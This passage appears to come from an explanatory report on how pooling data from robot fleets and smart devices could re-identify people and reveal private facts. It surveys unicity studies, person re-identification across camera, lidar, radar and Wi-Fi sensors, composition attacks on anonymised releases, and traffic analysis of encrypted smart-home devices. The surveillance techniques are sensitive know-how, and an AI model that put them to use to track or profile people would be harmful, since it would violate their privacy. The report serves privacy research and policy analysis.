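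Nobody had run the experiment needed to set such limits for the questions police ask, and Bellovin and colleagues were not sure that anyone could. The threshold would depend on the training data, the algorithm and the question, so courts would have to revisit it every few years as algorithms improved. Another problem with the 50% rule is that software needs no tracking data to guess a trait that most people share. A better test would be how much the tracking improved the guess. Kerr criticised the paper. Bellovin replied in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), but accepted that the reply left several of Kerr's questions open, including whether courts should adopt the mosaic theory at all.

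After *Chatrie*, judges cannot use a one-week limit to decide cases about phone location records, but they could still use this kind of measurement to assess how much a plate reader network or robot fleet reveals. They would also need to know how easily someone can identify the people in the records.

### Identification in bits

Researchers often use bits to measure progress towards identifying someone. Each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking out one person in a million takes about 20 bits, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Picking out one person on Earth takes about 33 bits. A fact that is true of a fraction p of the population supplies log₂(1/p) bits.

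Suppose that 1,000 of a city's million residents pass a particular corner between nine and ten on Monday morning. A robot that records someone there supplies about 10 bits. If another robot records the same person that evening in a different district, at a spot with the same number of passers-by, it may supply another 10. Together, the 20 bits would leave about one candidate.

The bits add up like this only if passing the first corner makes someone neither more nor less likely to pass the second. Suppose instead that the second robot is 50 metres along the same pavement, and half the people who pass the first robot also pass the second. The second sighting then supplies one bit, and 500 candidates remain. A second sighting supplies log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the fraction of the *remaining* candidates who fit it. It can supply more bits than it would alone if people who pass the first corner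 hardly ever pass the second.

Different sensors can also record the same information. A camera image of a very tall man and a lidar scan that measures his height mostly repeat each other. The signal from his phone would add much more because it doesn't depend on his height. A company that pools data from five sensors therefore gets five times the identifying information only if the sensors measure unrelated things.

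### Unicity

Unicity is the share of people in a dataset who are singled out by a given number of known points, each a place and a time. To measure it, researchers take a few random points from one person's record and check whether anyone else's record contains all of them. They repeat this for many people.

The best-known study, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), used fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave only the hour and the phone antenna, but four points were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser helped little, since uniqueness fell roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. Read as a simple power law, this means data ten times coarser would still single out about four-fifths as many people. Some points also identify people much more easily than others. In an example that Bellovin and colleagues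 quote from the study, being on the MIT campus at 3 a.m. is more likely to single someone out than being in central Boston on a Friday evening.

Other datasets give broadly similar results. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) examined three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people and found that four points singled out 90% of them, and that knowing the price of a purchase increased the risk. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone users in Shenzhen, found that four points singled out nearly 75%, and that further points raised this only to about 80%.

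Critics objected that people look unique in these datasets only because the datasets are small. The data scientist Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection with phone records from a million people. The share of people singled out by three known points fell only from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. Four points still singled out 98% of people among a million, and they used a model to estimate that the share would be 93% among 60 million.

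They also explained that El Emam's estimate was so low because his method treats everyone as either unique or identical to exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible answer. When they applied it to a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. The reply is convincing about the method, but the 93% figure is still an extrapolation from a dataset one-sixtieth of the size. The lower bound they proved for 60 million people, which assumes that people move independently of one another, is only 22% with four points but 87% with five.

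These figures do not transfer directly to robots. Phone and card companies already store each customer's records under one account number, so every point in a trace belongs to the same person. A pavement robot that films a pedestrian on Monday and again on Thursday has two separate recordings until somebody links them.

### Being unique and being named

A person's trace can be unique in a dataset without revealing who she is. Four points might single it out among a million, but someone would still need outside information to put a name to it, such as having seen her at those four places or holding another dataset that includes her name and some of the same movements.

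Matching two datasets is much harder than the unicity figures suggest. Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017), in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, tried to match 2.8 million phone users in Singapore to 3.3 million public transport cards, using a week of records from each. For each card, they looked for the phone most often nearby at about the same time. They ruled out any phone with an "alibi", meaning it was too far away when someone used the card.

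Kondor and colleagues estimated that this would find the right phone for 16.8% of typical riders after one week and more than 55% after four. For a randomly chosen pair of records belonging to one person, including people who rarely travelled or called, the one-week figure was about 8%. Matching was difficult because people seldom make a call just as they board a bus, so most records in one dataset had no counterpart in the other. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, because the researchers had no list of true matches to check against.

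Success depended mostly on how many records the two datasets had from the same moments. For typical riders whose phones produced over 1,000 records a week, the estimated success rate exceeded 90%. Robots that log continuously could produce that many records, but only of people who spend a lot of time near them. That would easily include the owner of a household vacuum, but not most pedestrians a delivery robot passes.

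### How identification scales with population

Pooling adds information about each person, which makes identification easier, but it also adds people they could be confused with. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) model how accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. They measure "correctness", the average chance of matching a record to the right person. If four people share the same known details, each has a one in four chance of being matched correctly. None of them would count towards unicity, the share of people whose details are unique, so correctness can be well above unicity.

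The model has two parameters, the average number of bits that the known details supply and a measure of how unevenly people are spread across the possible details. The second matters because an average can hide large groups of people who look alike. With an average of 40 bits, more than the 33 supposedly needed to identify anyone on Earth, correctness for the world's population could range from 99% down to 45%, depending on how uneven the spread is.

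A researcher can fit the model to results from small tests and then forecast accuracy in larger populations. If a method is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 is about 21%. Rocher and colleagues checked the model against 476 accuracy curves. When they forecast accuracy for populations ten times larger, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for matching on exact details and 10 points for machine-learning methods such as face recognition.

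Some identification methods stay accurate in large groups much better than others. According to the model, one face recognition system would still pick the right person from a single photograph 62% of the time among everyone on Earth. Identifying people by their writing style works well in small groups but deteriorates quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. A laboratory test in which a robot recognises 50 volunteers by their walk is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform in a city until someone has tested it on several group sizes. A method that is right only 5% of the time on average may still be unsafe, because it may be right nearly every time about a few unusual people.

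### How much of a city a fleet can cover

Combining sightings matters only for people whom the robots encounter, so it depends on how much of a city the fleet covers. The best evidence on coverage comes from research on taxis carrying sensors for measurements such as air quality. *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets* (O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues, 2018) analysed taxi trips in nine cities and found that ten random taxis cover a third of Manhattan's street segments in a day. About 30 taxis cover half, but covering 85% takes more than 1,000, according to *Taking a city's pulse with moveable sensors* (MIT News).

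Growth in coverage slows because taxis keep returning to the same popular streets. O'Keeffe and colleagues model each street as a bin and each taxi's passage along it as a ball dropped into that bin. If a street receives a fraction p of all taxi traffic, the probability that V taxis, each driving along B street segments a day, all miss it that day is about (1 − p)^(B×V). As the fleet grows, this probability soon approaches zero for a busy street but stays close to one for a quiet street. O'Keeffe and colleagues left out streets that no taxi in their data used, so true coverage is somewhat lower.

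Other cities show the same mix of wide reach and gaps. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) describes a study in which 120 taxis covered 80% of central Rome in 24 hours, and another in which 100 taxis in Porto reached much of the city at certain times but did not return often enough for some uses. Robotaxis probably have similar coverage. Delivery robots that work from one shop may be more like buses and refuse lorries, which cover less ground but pass the same places predictably.

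These studies count a street as covered if at least one taxi drove along it that day. A pedestrian who walked there an hour later would not appear in the recording, so the studies measure which places a fleet records, not which people.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often robots might see one person. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose there is one robot per square kilometre, and each can recognise people up to 20 metres away. A pedestrian spends ten hours a week outdoors, and she and the robots move relative to each other at 1.5 metres per second. Relative to the robots, she travels along the middle of a strip 40 metres wide, and every robot in that strip sees her. Over ten hours the strip covers 40 × 1.5 × 36,000 square metres, or 2.16 square kilometres, so robots see her about 2.2 times a week.

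If encounters are random and independent, the number of sightings follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting chance events. The probability of four or more sightings is then about 17%. If five such fleets work in the same city and pool their records, the average rises to 10.8 sightings and the probability of four or more rises to about 99%. The table also includes a person who spends only three hours a week outdoors.

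| Hours outdoors per week | Fleets | Average sightings | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One | 2.2 | 17% |
| 10 | Five, pooled | 10.8 | 99% |
| 3 | One | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 3 | Five, pooled | 3.2 | 41% |

One company with five times as many robots would get the same results. Pooling matters because it lets several small fleets, none of which sees most people often, get results that would otherwise require a large fleet.

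The calculation is fragile, mainly because neither people nor robots move at random. Suppose each fleet keeps to the same popular streets, so that a fifth of residents get all the sightings and the rest get none. One fleet can still average 2.2 sightings per resident, with about 20% of residents seen at least four times. But pooling five such fleets leaves that share at 20%, because it only adds sightings of the same people. If each fleet instead covered a different fifth of the city, pooling would again bring the share to about 99%. The benefit of pooling depends heavily on how much the fleets' territories overlap, and the taxi studies suggest that they would overlap a good deal.

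Other assumptions could make the result too high or too low. Walls and parked cars block a robot's view, which reduces sightings. But people and robots both keep to streets and pavements, so they meet more often than they would if they were spread evenly over the map.

Four sightings may also provide more or less information than four of the random points in the phone studies. People spend most of their time in a few places. In *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals*, a study of students, knowing the positions of about 20 Wi-Fi routers per person was enough to locate people 90% of the time. Four sightings outside someone's front door may therefore all provide the same few bits. But a robot's sighting can be much more precise than an antenna record, so sightings in different places might each provide more bits than a phone point. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that replacing people's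 real places or times with uniformly random ones made unicity look higher than it was, which is a good reason to distrust a model that assumes random encounters.

### When links fail

The robots' owners must also work out that the sightings are of the same person. Joining four sightings into a chain takes three links. If each link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A chain of eleven sightings needs ten links, and the probability that all ten are right is only about 35%.

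Longer chains are therefore more likely to contain a mistake, though one mistake need not make the whole chain useless. An analyst could discard doubtful links and still have four good sightings out of eleven. She could also use alibis, as Kondor and colleagues did, to reject any link that would put someone in two distant places at once.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If software recognises a man by his red coat, it may link him correctly all week and then lose track of him when he changes it. The 90% figure is also invented, and experiments on recognising people across sensors give widely varying results. Rocher and colleagues' work suggests that accuracy would probably be lower in a pool covering a whole city than in a test on a few hundred people.

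### Composition in differential privacy

Companies may want to publish statistics from their robots, such as how busy a street is, without sharing the underlying records, but separate releases can combine to expose someone. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals that each publish patient records with the names removed and the ages and postcodes made less precise. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and that she visited both hospitals. Four records from one hospital and six from the other match her age and postcode. AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer learns that she has it.

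Each hospital had followed a standard rule called *k*-anonymity, which hides every person in a group of at least *k* similar people. The rule failed because neither hospital accounted for what the other had published. Ganta and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on two census databases and confirmed that *k*-anonymity and several later variants were vulnerable. Robot companies serving the same neighbourhood would be in much the same position as the hospitals.

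Differential privacy limits this kind of harm, and companies can add up the limits across releases. It requires a company to include random noise in whatever it releases, so that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. A release can also shift an observer's odds between two possibilities about that person's data by at most the same factor, whatever else the observer knows.

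At ε = 0.1, one release can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. If the observer thought there was a 1% chance that a woman's data showed a daily visit to a clinic, the release could raise that to about 1.1%. But under the basic composition rule, the values of ε add up. Fifty such releases that all include her data have a total ε of 5, so together they can multiply the odds by as much as e^5, or about 148, which could raise the observer's estimate from 1% to about 60%.

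This is a worst case, in which every release points to the same conclusion as strongly as it can. A more advanced bound gives a factor of about 70 for the same fifty releases, if one accepts a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. The basic bound is useful because it holds even when the releases come from different companies that know nothing of each other. *Achieving Dalenius' Goal of Data Privacy with Practical Assumptions* (2017) distinguishes this situation from repeated queries of a single dataset, which are easier to manage because one organisation can keep count of them.

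The protection also depends on what each ε covers. If a company's guarantee covers a single sighting and a person appears in the data eleven times, a release at ε = 0.1 could shift the odds about her whole record by a factor of three. When several fleets record the same person, each company can keep its own total ε low, but her combined total is higher, and no single company can calculate it. Differential privacy also does nothing to protect the original logs, which stay in the pool.

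## Experiments on recognising the same person across sensors

Researchers have measured how often software correctly links two recordings of the same person. For the main sensors that robots carry, the results range from nearly 100% to little better than guessing. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the person has changed clothes or whether weeks have passed between recordings.

### Signatures and matching

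Most recognition systems work in roughly the same way. Software separates the person from the background, and a neural network converts the recording into a list of several hundred numbers, which serves as a signature. During training, researchers give the network many recordings of known people and adjust it until signatures of the same person are closer than signatures of different people. To search a store of recordings, the software computes the signature of a new recording and ranks the stored recordings by how close their signatures are to it.

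Researchers usually report top-match accuracy, the share of searches in which the closest stored recording is of the right person. This can overstate how well a robot fleet could track someone, because a search counts as a success even if it finds one sighting of a person and misses nine others. Mean average precision is stricter, because it is high only if nearly all of the person's recordings rank near the top, as they would need to for someone to reconstruct her movements.

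### Cameras and changes of clothes

Image-matching software is good at recognising people across cameras when they are wearing the same clothes. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a top-match accuracy of 96.5% on Market1501, a standard collection of photographs of 1,501 people taken by different cameras, and 86.8% on a harder collection called MSMT17. At 96.5%, three matches in a row would all be correct about 90% of the time.

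Accuracy falls sharply when people change their clothes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning*, tested one system with and without a change of clothes. On PRCC, a collection of 221 people with two outfits each, the top match was always right when the clothes were the same but only 68.0% of the time when they were different. On LTCC, which has 152 people with up to 14 outfits, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 53.6%. Guessing would be right only one or two per cent of the time, so the system still often recognised people in different clothes. But its mean average precision on LTCC was just 27.2% after a change of clothes, so it ranked many recordings of the right person below recordings of strangers.

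Clothing is the most useful clue for recognising someone on the same day, but it becomes misleading later. Xiao and colleagues' system can be set to "unchanged" or "changed" clothes, or to a neutral mode. The network responded mostly to clothing on the "unchanged" setting and to the outline of the body on the "changed" setting. Choosing the wrong setting lowered accuracy by about six percentage points on PRCC with changed clothes. A fleet operator would rarely know which setting was right, so would have to use the neutral one. With that setting, the system found the right person 54.5% of the time on DeepChange, a collection of 1,121 people recorded by 17 outdoor surveillance cameras.

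Other recent systems have the same weakness. When people had changed clothes, *QA-ReID* (2026) reached 64.1% on PRCC and 42.9% on LTCC. *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2026) reached 74.4% and 56.1%. Even at the higher rates, a system linking someone across three changes of clothes would get all three links right only about 41% of the time on PRCC and 18% on LTCC.

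These systems match images of the whole body. A robot close enough to photograph a face could match the face instead, unless its owner blurs faces, and a change of clothes would not affect that match. The clothing results therefore apply mainly to people whom robots record from a distance or from behind.

### Gait from lidar

Lidar measures distance, not colour, so a change of clothes affects it less than it affects a camera. Recognition software deletes the points that belong to the floor and walls and turns the rest into a small depth picture of the person. A network then takes a sequence of these pictures, compares horizontal strips of the body over time and condenses them into a signature. Researchers call this gait recognition, though it is often unclear how much such systems rely on people's walk and how much on their build.

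In *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) compared lidar with seven other kinds of sensing on the same people. They recorded 199 volunteers walking along a path in a Karlsruhe laboratory, with each kind of sensor in four positions. They made the first recordings in November 2024, and 64 of the volunteers came back in February 2025, March 2025 or both. The table gives the best result for each kind of sensor across all positions and recognition systems. Guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

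| Sensor | Same visit | Different visit |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 100% | 73% |
| Depth camera | 100% | 77% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100% | 54% |
| Thermal camera | 100% | 72% |
| Lidar | 100% | 78% |
| Millimetre-wave radar | 83% | 9% |
| Wi-Fi, detailed signal data | 99.6% | 2% |
| Wi-Fi, beamforming feedback | 99.3% | 1% |

Here, software identified people from lidar and depth-camera data at least as well as from video, even though companies and researchers often recommend these sensors as more private. The comparison is somewhat unfair to video, because the software reduced each video to a silhouette and discarded faces and colours. The result shows that replacing a camera with lidar does not make people anonymous, but not that lidar reveals as much as an ordinary camera does.

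The conditions were also easier than those on a street. Participants walked alone along a fixed line, and Todt and colleagues had asked them not to wear loose clothes or heels. But the participants were mostly students, with an average age of 23, and a group of similar people may be harder to tell apart than the general public.

A larger experiment found that colour video recognised people better than lidar when they put on a backpack, but worse when they changed clothes. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMGait*, recorded 1,015 people with five fixed sensors, trained their software on 300 of them and tested it on the other 715. Participants walked a star-shaped route so that the sensors recorded them from ten directions, and the scores count only matches between different directions. With a backpack, video found the right person 99.2% of the time and lidar 83.9%. With a change of clothes,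 video fell to 38.5% and lidar to 55.6%. A robotaxi with both sensors could use the camera to follow someone through an afternoon and rely more on lidar the next day, when the person may have changed clothes.

### Millimetre-wave radar

Millimetre-wave radar sends out short radio signals, called chirps, whose frequency rises steadily. An echo from a person arrives after a short delay, so its frequency is slightly lower than that of the chirp still going out, and the difference gives the distance. Changes in the echo from one chirp to the next show how fast the person is approaching or moving away, and differences in the echo between antennas give the direction. The result is a sparse cloud of points, each with a position and a speed.

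Because people rarely walk far indoors without stopping, *Beyond Gait* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radar could identify them from ordinary household movements. The researchers used one fixed radar to record eleven volunteers over several days as they walked about, sat down, lay down and got up again in a four-by-eight-metre conference room. They also had the volunteers change their outer clothing. One half of the researchers' network combines all the points from a clip to capture body shape, and the other processes the frames in sequence to capture movement.

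From clips lasting about a second, the radar system identified the right person out of eleven 70.2% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Most homes have fewer than eleven residents, so telling them apart should be easier. But the processing removes echoes from anything motionless, so someone who sits or lies completely still disappears from the data.

Radar was much less accurate with larger groups. Todt and colleagues tested an existing system, mmGaitNet, which from one position identified 81% of walks among 10 people, 73% among 20 and only 23% among 199. The best radar system in their experiment was 83% accurate within a visit but 9% accurate across visits. In Hou and colleagues' test with 715 people, radar alone identified people carrying a backpack correctly at most 5.1% of the time. On this evidence, radar could help a home robot tell family members apart but could not pick someone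 out in a city without other sensors.

### Wi-Fi signals and the BFId study

Wi-Fi can identify people from the way their bodies disturb radio signals, even if they carry no device. To steer its signal towards each phone or laptop on its network, a modern router sends out a test signal, and each device replies with a compressed summary of how that signal changed on the way. These replies, called beamforming feedback, are not encrypted, and any ordinary Wi-Fi card within range can record them without joining the network. A household robot with Wi-Fi may already have the hardware to do this.

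In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people walking through a room and obtained usable feedback from 161. Their network took in about 40 replies from each walk, in order, and chose one of the 161 people. It was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for guessing. Although it had trained only on normal walking, it still worked when people hurried or carried a crate. Discarding many of the replies made little difference.

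The researchers also tested whether the network was just recognising the state of the room at a particular time. They gave it recordings of the empty room between visits and checked whether its top two guesses were the people who had come just before and just after. This happened only 2.3% of the time, so the network was probably responding to something about the people themselves.

But a network trained on radio signals from November was almost unable to identify who was walking through the room months later, as the 1% figure in the *MultiGait* table shows. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy nearly as much. *BFId* trained the network on signals from one antenna position and tested it on another, and accuracy was mostly below 5%. It exceeded 25% in one case, where one antenna was directly above the other.

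Critical Comms' *Wi-Fi routers turned into surveillance devices* gives a more alarming account, reporting that the method identified 197 people with almost 100% accuracy "independently of the perspective". The network worked from every position, including one in a neighbouring room, but only after it had been trained on data from that position.

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe worry about protesters who leave their phones at home to avoid being tracked. If the protesters had carried their phones past the same café on other days, someone could have learned their Wi-Fi signatures then and could recognise them on the day of the protest. The later results suggest this would not yet work across a gap of weeks or months. A gap of one day is more worrying, but none of these experiments tested it.

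For a robot fleet, the dependence on viewpoint is probably the bigger obstacle. A robot that only listens could move around a café without changing the viewpoint, because the viewpoint depends on the path between the router and the devices that reply. But the library next door has a different router, walls and devices, so a signature from the café would probably be useless there. Beamforming feedback could reveal who is in one room, but it is little help in following a person from place to place.

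### Matching one sensor with another

In a mixed fleet, the software may have to match a lidar recording from one robot with a camera recording from another. Hou and colleagues tested this. Given a silhouette from a camera, their software found the same person among lidar recordings 59.6% of the time when the person had put on a backpack and 24.8% when they had changed clothes. Searching from lidar to camera gave 50.8% and 22.5%.

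Depth cameras and lidar did worse when matched with each other, at about 36% with a backpack, even though both measure shape. A second model, trained on all the sensors together, raised this to about 50% and improved most of the other pairings, though it still averaged only 19.7% with changed clothes. These figures are far above chance, since guessing among 715 people would succeed about once in 700 attempts, but well below what either sensor achieves when matching its own kind of recording. Joining records from different companies' robots would therefore tend to be hardest where the robots differ most, unless something else, such as an address or an account, links the records.

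### Combining sensors on the same people

Using several sensors at once helps a great deal, at least after a change of clothes. Hou and colleagues measured the gain on the same 715 people:

| Input, with changed clothes | Top-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Camera silhouette | 47.0% |
| Lidar | 55.6% |
| Radar | 1.2% |
| Silhouette and lidar | 66.7% |
| Silhouette and radar | 60.1% |

The most surprising result is that radar, which is almost useless alone, improved recognition by 13 percentage points when combined with the silhouette. This is probably because a weak clue can help to choose between the two or three people who remain likely matches after the silhouette is used, even though it cannot pick one person from 715. Adding a few independent bits of information has the same effect.

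Hou and colleagues' second model could take nine inputs derived from all five sensors. When people had changed clothes, the best single input, infrared video, scored 55.7%, and all nine together scored 83.5%. Most of that gain came from the first few additions. Seven inputs scored 83.0%, and the last two, which came from the same colour camera as some of the others, added half a point. When people only carried a backpack, colour video alone was right 99.0% of the time, so more inputs could add almost nothing.

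All the sensors in this experiment recorded the same walk, and the stored recording used for matching came from the same combination of sensors, so these gains should not be treated as the effect of pooling. One robotaxi with several kinds of sensor can meet those conditions, but five robots that each carry one sensor and pass someone at different times would face the harder problem of matching recordings from different sensors. The gains are good evidence that a single robotaxi can recognise people better than a camera on a lamp post can, and weaker evidence about a mixed fleet.

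### Sensors that move

None of these experiments matched people across several moving robots. The lidar, radar and Wi-Fi sensors were fixed in place, and the DeepChange recordings came from fixed surveillance cameras. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* that recordings from self-driving vehicles could be used to track any chosen pedestrian, and that vehicles sharing a city could form a surveillance network. This is plausible, but the claim is about what the data contains, not how often the tracking would succeed.

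Several of the systems depend on the sensor staying still. Todt and colleagues isolated people in the depth recordings by subtracting an image of the empty room, and removed the background from the lidar data by drawing a box around the walking path by hand. A delivery robot on a new street has neither an image of the empty street nor a known walking path. Wang and colleagues' radar system removed anything motionless, but from a moving robot, walls and parked cars would appear to move too. Engineers could correct for the robot's motion, and self-driving cars already have to separate pedestrians from the background to avoid them. The correction would introduce some error, though, and people on a street also walk behind bins, turn corners and cross in front of one another.

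Movement could also help. A robot can get much closer than a ceiling camera, and one travelling beside a pedestrian could record her for longer and from more angles. An experiment is needed to show whether accuracy would rise or fall overall.

### Closed lists and open crowds

Nearly all the accuracy figures above come from closed-list tests, in which the right person is always among the candidates. The software only has to choose the best match, without having to detect people who are not on the list.

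The BFId network has one output for each of its 161 people and picks the highest, so it would identify a stranger who walked through the room as one of the 161. Hou and colleagues' test is more realistic because the software had not been trained on the 715 people and had to match them by comparing signatures. However, everyone they searched for was in the store. Wang and colleagues also tested their radar network on people it had not been trained on, with a mean average precision of up to 75.4%.

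In an open crowd, most of the people a robot passes may have no stored signature. The software then needs a threshold for how close two signatures must be before it declares a match. A loose threshold produces false matches between strangers, and a strict one misses real matches. Top-match accuracy does not measure either error, so a system that scores 99% on a closed list may have a low or a high rate of false matches.

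Closed-list accuracy can also fall because the store grows. Hou and colleagues ran each search twice. The first time, the store held two recordings of each person walking normally, all from one direction, about 1,400 in total. The second time, they added all their other recordings of everyone except the person being searched for, from all directions and in all clothes, making the store about 20 times larger. When that person had changed clothes, accuracy was lower with the larger store, falling from 79.4% to 55.6% for lidar and from 73.7% to 47.0% for silhouettes. A fleet that keeps months of recordings would have a store much more like the second.

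How much this matters depends on where the robot works. In a home, a closed list is mostly accurate, because the same few people are there nearly every day and the robot can collect plenty of examples of each. On a street, almost everyone would be missing from the list. Homes also have occasional visitors, such as the carer in the earlier example. Software with examples of only the resident would have to detect that the carer was someone new, or it would record her movements as the resident's.

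### How false matches multiply in a city

Suppose someone wants to find one woman in recordings made by a city's robots. In one day the robots record pedestrians 500,000 times, and five of those sightings are of her. The software recognises her 80% of the time and wrongly matches a stranger to her once in every 1,000 comparisons. These numbers are assumptions, because none of the experiments above measured a false-match rate in an open crowd.

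The software would find four of her five sightings, but it would also wrongly flag about 500 sightings of other people. Fewer than 1% of its matches would be right, even though it correctly rejects 99.9% of sightings of strangers. For half of the matches to be right, the false-match rate would have to fall to about one in 125,000.

A searcher who already knows roughly where she was can do much better:

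| Search | Sightings searched | Sightings of her | Correct matches | False matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, one day | 500,000 | 5 | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| One neighbourhood, one hour | 2,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 44% |
| Her own doorstep, one day | 40 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 98% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, and only the number of strangers changes. An address from a delivery company or a drop-off time from a taxi company can therefore help a search more than a better camera would, because it rules out most of the people who could be mistaken for her. Pooling could make recognition more dangerous in this way even if the sensors don't improve.

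Tracking everyone at once is far harder than finding one person. If the 500,000 sightings are of 100,000 people, five times each, then a million pairs of sightings show the same person, and the software would find 800,000 of them. But there are about 125 billion possible pairs, so it would also make about 125 million false links, or roughly 156 for every correct one. An operator could discard many of the false links by checking whether anyone could have travelled from one sighting to the other in the time between them.

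The remaining false links would be concentrated among people who look alike, because software confuses them with each other. If a neighbour of similar height and build wears a similar coat and walks the same street each morning, the software might repeatedly mistake her for the woman. Checking for impossible journeys would rarely catch the mistake, and repeated matches would make the wrong record look more reliable.

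## Experiments on inferring private facts from combined data

A delivery company already knows the addresses it serves, and a neighbour who eavesdrops on the Wi-Fi next door usually knows who lives there, so neither needs to recognise anyone by their walk or coat. They can use the records to learn when people in the household sleep, whether anyone is home or who might be ill.

Software can infer some of these facts from a single device's data, which may be a serious loss of privacy but is not a mosaic harm. To demonstrate a mosaic harm, researchers would have to try the same inference with each source alone and then with all the sources together, and few have done both.

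### Encrypted traffic from one device

Smart devices usually encrypt what they send, but an eavesdropper can still measure the size, timing and direction of each data packet. An early study, *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), examined a sleep monitor, a security camera, a switch and an Amazon Echo separately. Traffic from the switch alone showed when someone turned an appliance on or off.

Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, tested whether packet sizes could identify events involving a Roomba i7. They triggered six kinds of event ten times each in a home in Oslo and looked for packet sizes that appeared every time. Then they moved the robot to a home in Drammen, repeated the events and checked whether the same packet sizes identified them.

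| Event | What it suggests | Recognised, out of ten | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cleaning | The owner is probably out | 10 | 0 |
| Someone opens the app | The owner is using a phone | 10 | 0 |
| Someone removes the bin | Somebody is at home | 7 | 0 |
| Another device starts the cleaning | The owner may have just left | 6 | 10 |
| Someone starts cleaning from the app | The owner is using a phone | 0 | 0 |
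| Someone presses the robot's button | Somebody is at home | 0 | 0 |

The results for opening the app come from the looser of two signatures. The stricter one missed all ten events, and an eavesdropper would not have known in advance which to trust. Still, an eavesdropper could learn from the vacuum alone that somebody was at home or probably out. The experiment used data from only the vacuum, so it is evidence of a privacy risk from one robot, not of a mosaic harm.

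Researchers have inferred the movements of industrial and collaborative robots from encrypted traffic in *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) and *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023). Robots that repeat pre-set actions may be especially vulnerable. The movements of a home humanoid that does different chores each day would probably be harder to infer.

Sending all of a home's traffic through one encrypted connection doesn't necessarily protect privacy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a system, TrafficSpy, that separates the mixed traffic inside such a connection and infers people's habits from it.

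Electricity readings could reveal private facts without anyone pooling records from different companies. A meter measures the combined power use of every appliance in a home, but a kettle, an oven and a washing machine each change the total in a characteristic way, so software can estimate which of them are running. The readings could show, for example, that somebody now boils a kettle at 3 a.m. and no longer uses the oven. It is unclear how much a robot vacuum's log would add to what the meter reveals.

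### Several devices in one home

The attack in *Peek-a-Boo* (2018) goes further than reading devices one at a time. It identifies each device, detects when it is active, and works out its state, then infers what the resident is doing from the states of several devices. For instance, if an outdoor light, a door sensor, a hall motion sensor and a bedroom light respond in that order, someone has probably come home and gone to the bedroom.

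The researchers trained the last stage on recordings of 15 people in an emulated smart home. It identified six kinds of activity with 93% to 100% accuracy, though they tested it on only two recordings of each kind. The whole attack would be less accurate. If four stages were each right 94% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 78% of the time.

The researchers argued that some activities can be inferred correctly only with several devices, but they did not test how well one device would have done. The activities included entering or leaving the home, which a door sensor alone might reveal nearly as well. Wan, Xu and colleagues had the same aim with *IoTMosaic* (2022), which matches sequences of events from different devices to things people do. It identified thousands of activities over two months with 99% accuracy. That figure is for the devices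 together, so it does not show how much combining them improved accuracy.

A more realistic experiment took place in a five-room flat with about a dozen wireless devices. In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026) acted as a curious neighbour with ordinary programming skills. For three weeks they used three small computers to record Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, without decrypting anything.

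The resident's phone was the most revealing device. Its traffic showed when the resident was active, and its signal strength showed roughly where in the flat it was. Interpreting that location required knowing which room was which, and the other devices helped with this, since a laptop suggested an office and a television suggested a living room. When the laptop was busy and the phone stayed near it, the researchers inferred that the resident was working from home. When the laptop went quiet and the television and games console became active, the resident had probably finished work for the day.

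Unlike the other traffic studies, Roszeitis and colleagues compared what the phone alone revealed with what all the data revealed together, but they described the difference only in words. They did not measure how often their inferences would have been right in each case. Their method pointed towards the true location of only four of six stationary devices, and it could not tell whether the smart bulbs were on. The recording equipment was in the flat's own living room, so a real neighbour might get weaker signals. Burgiel's longer thesis, also called *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), used the phone's searches for Wi-Fi networks to fill gaps in the resident's weekly schedule.

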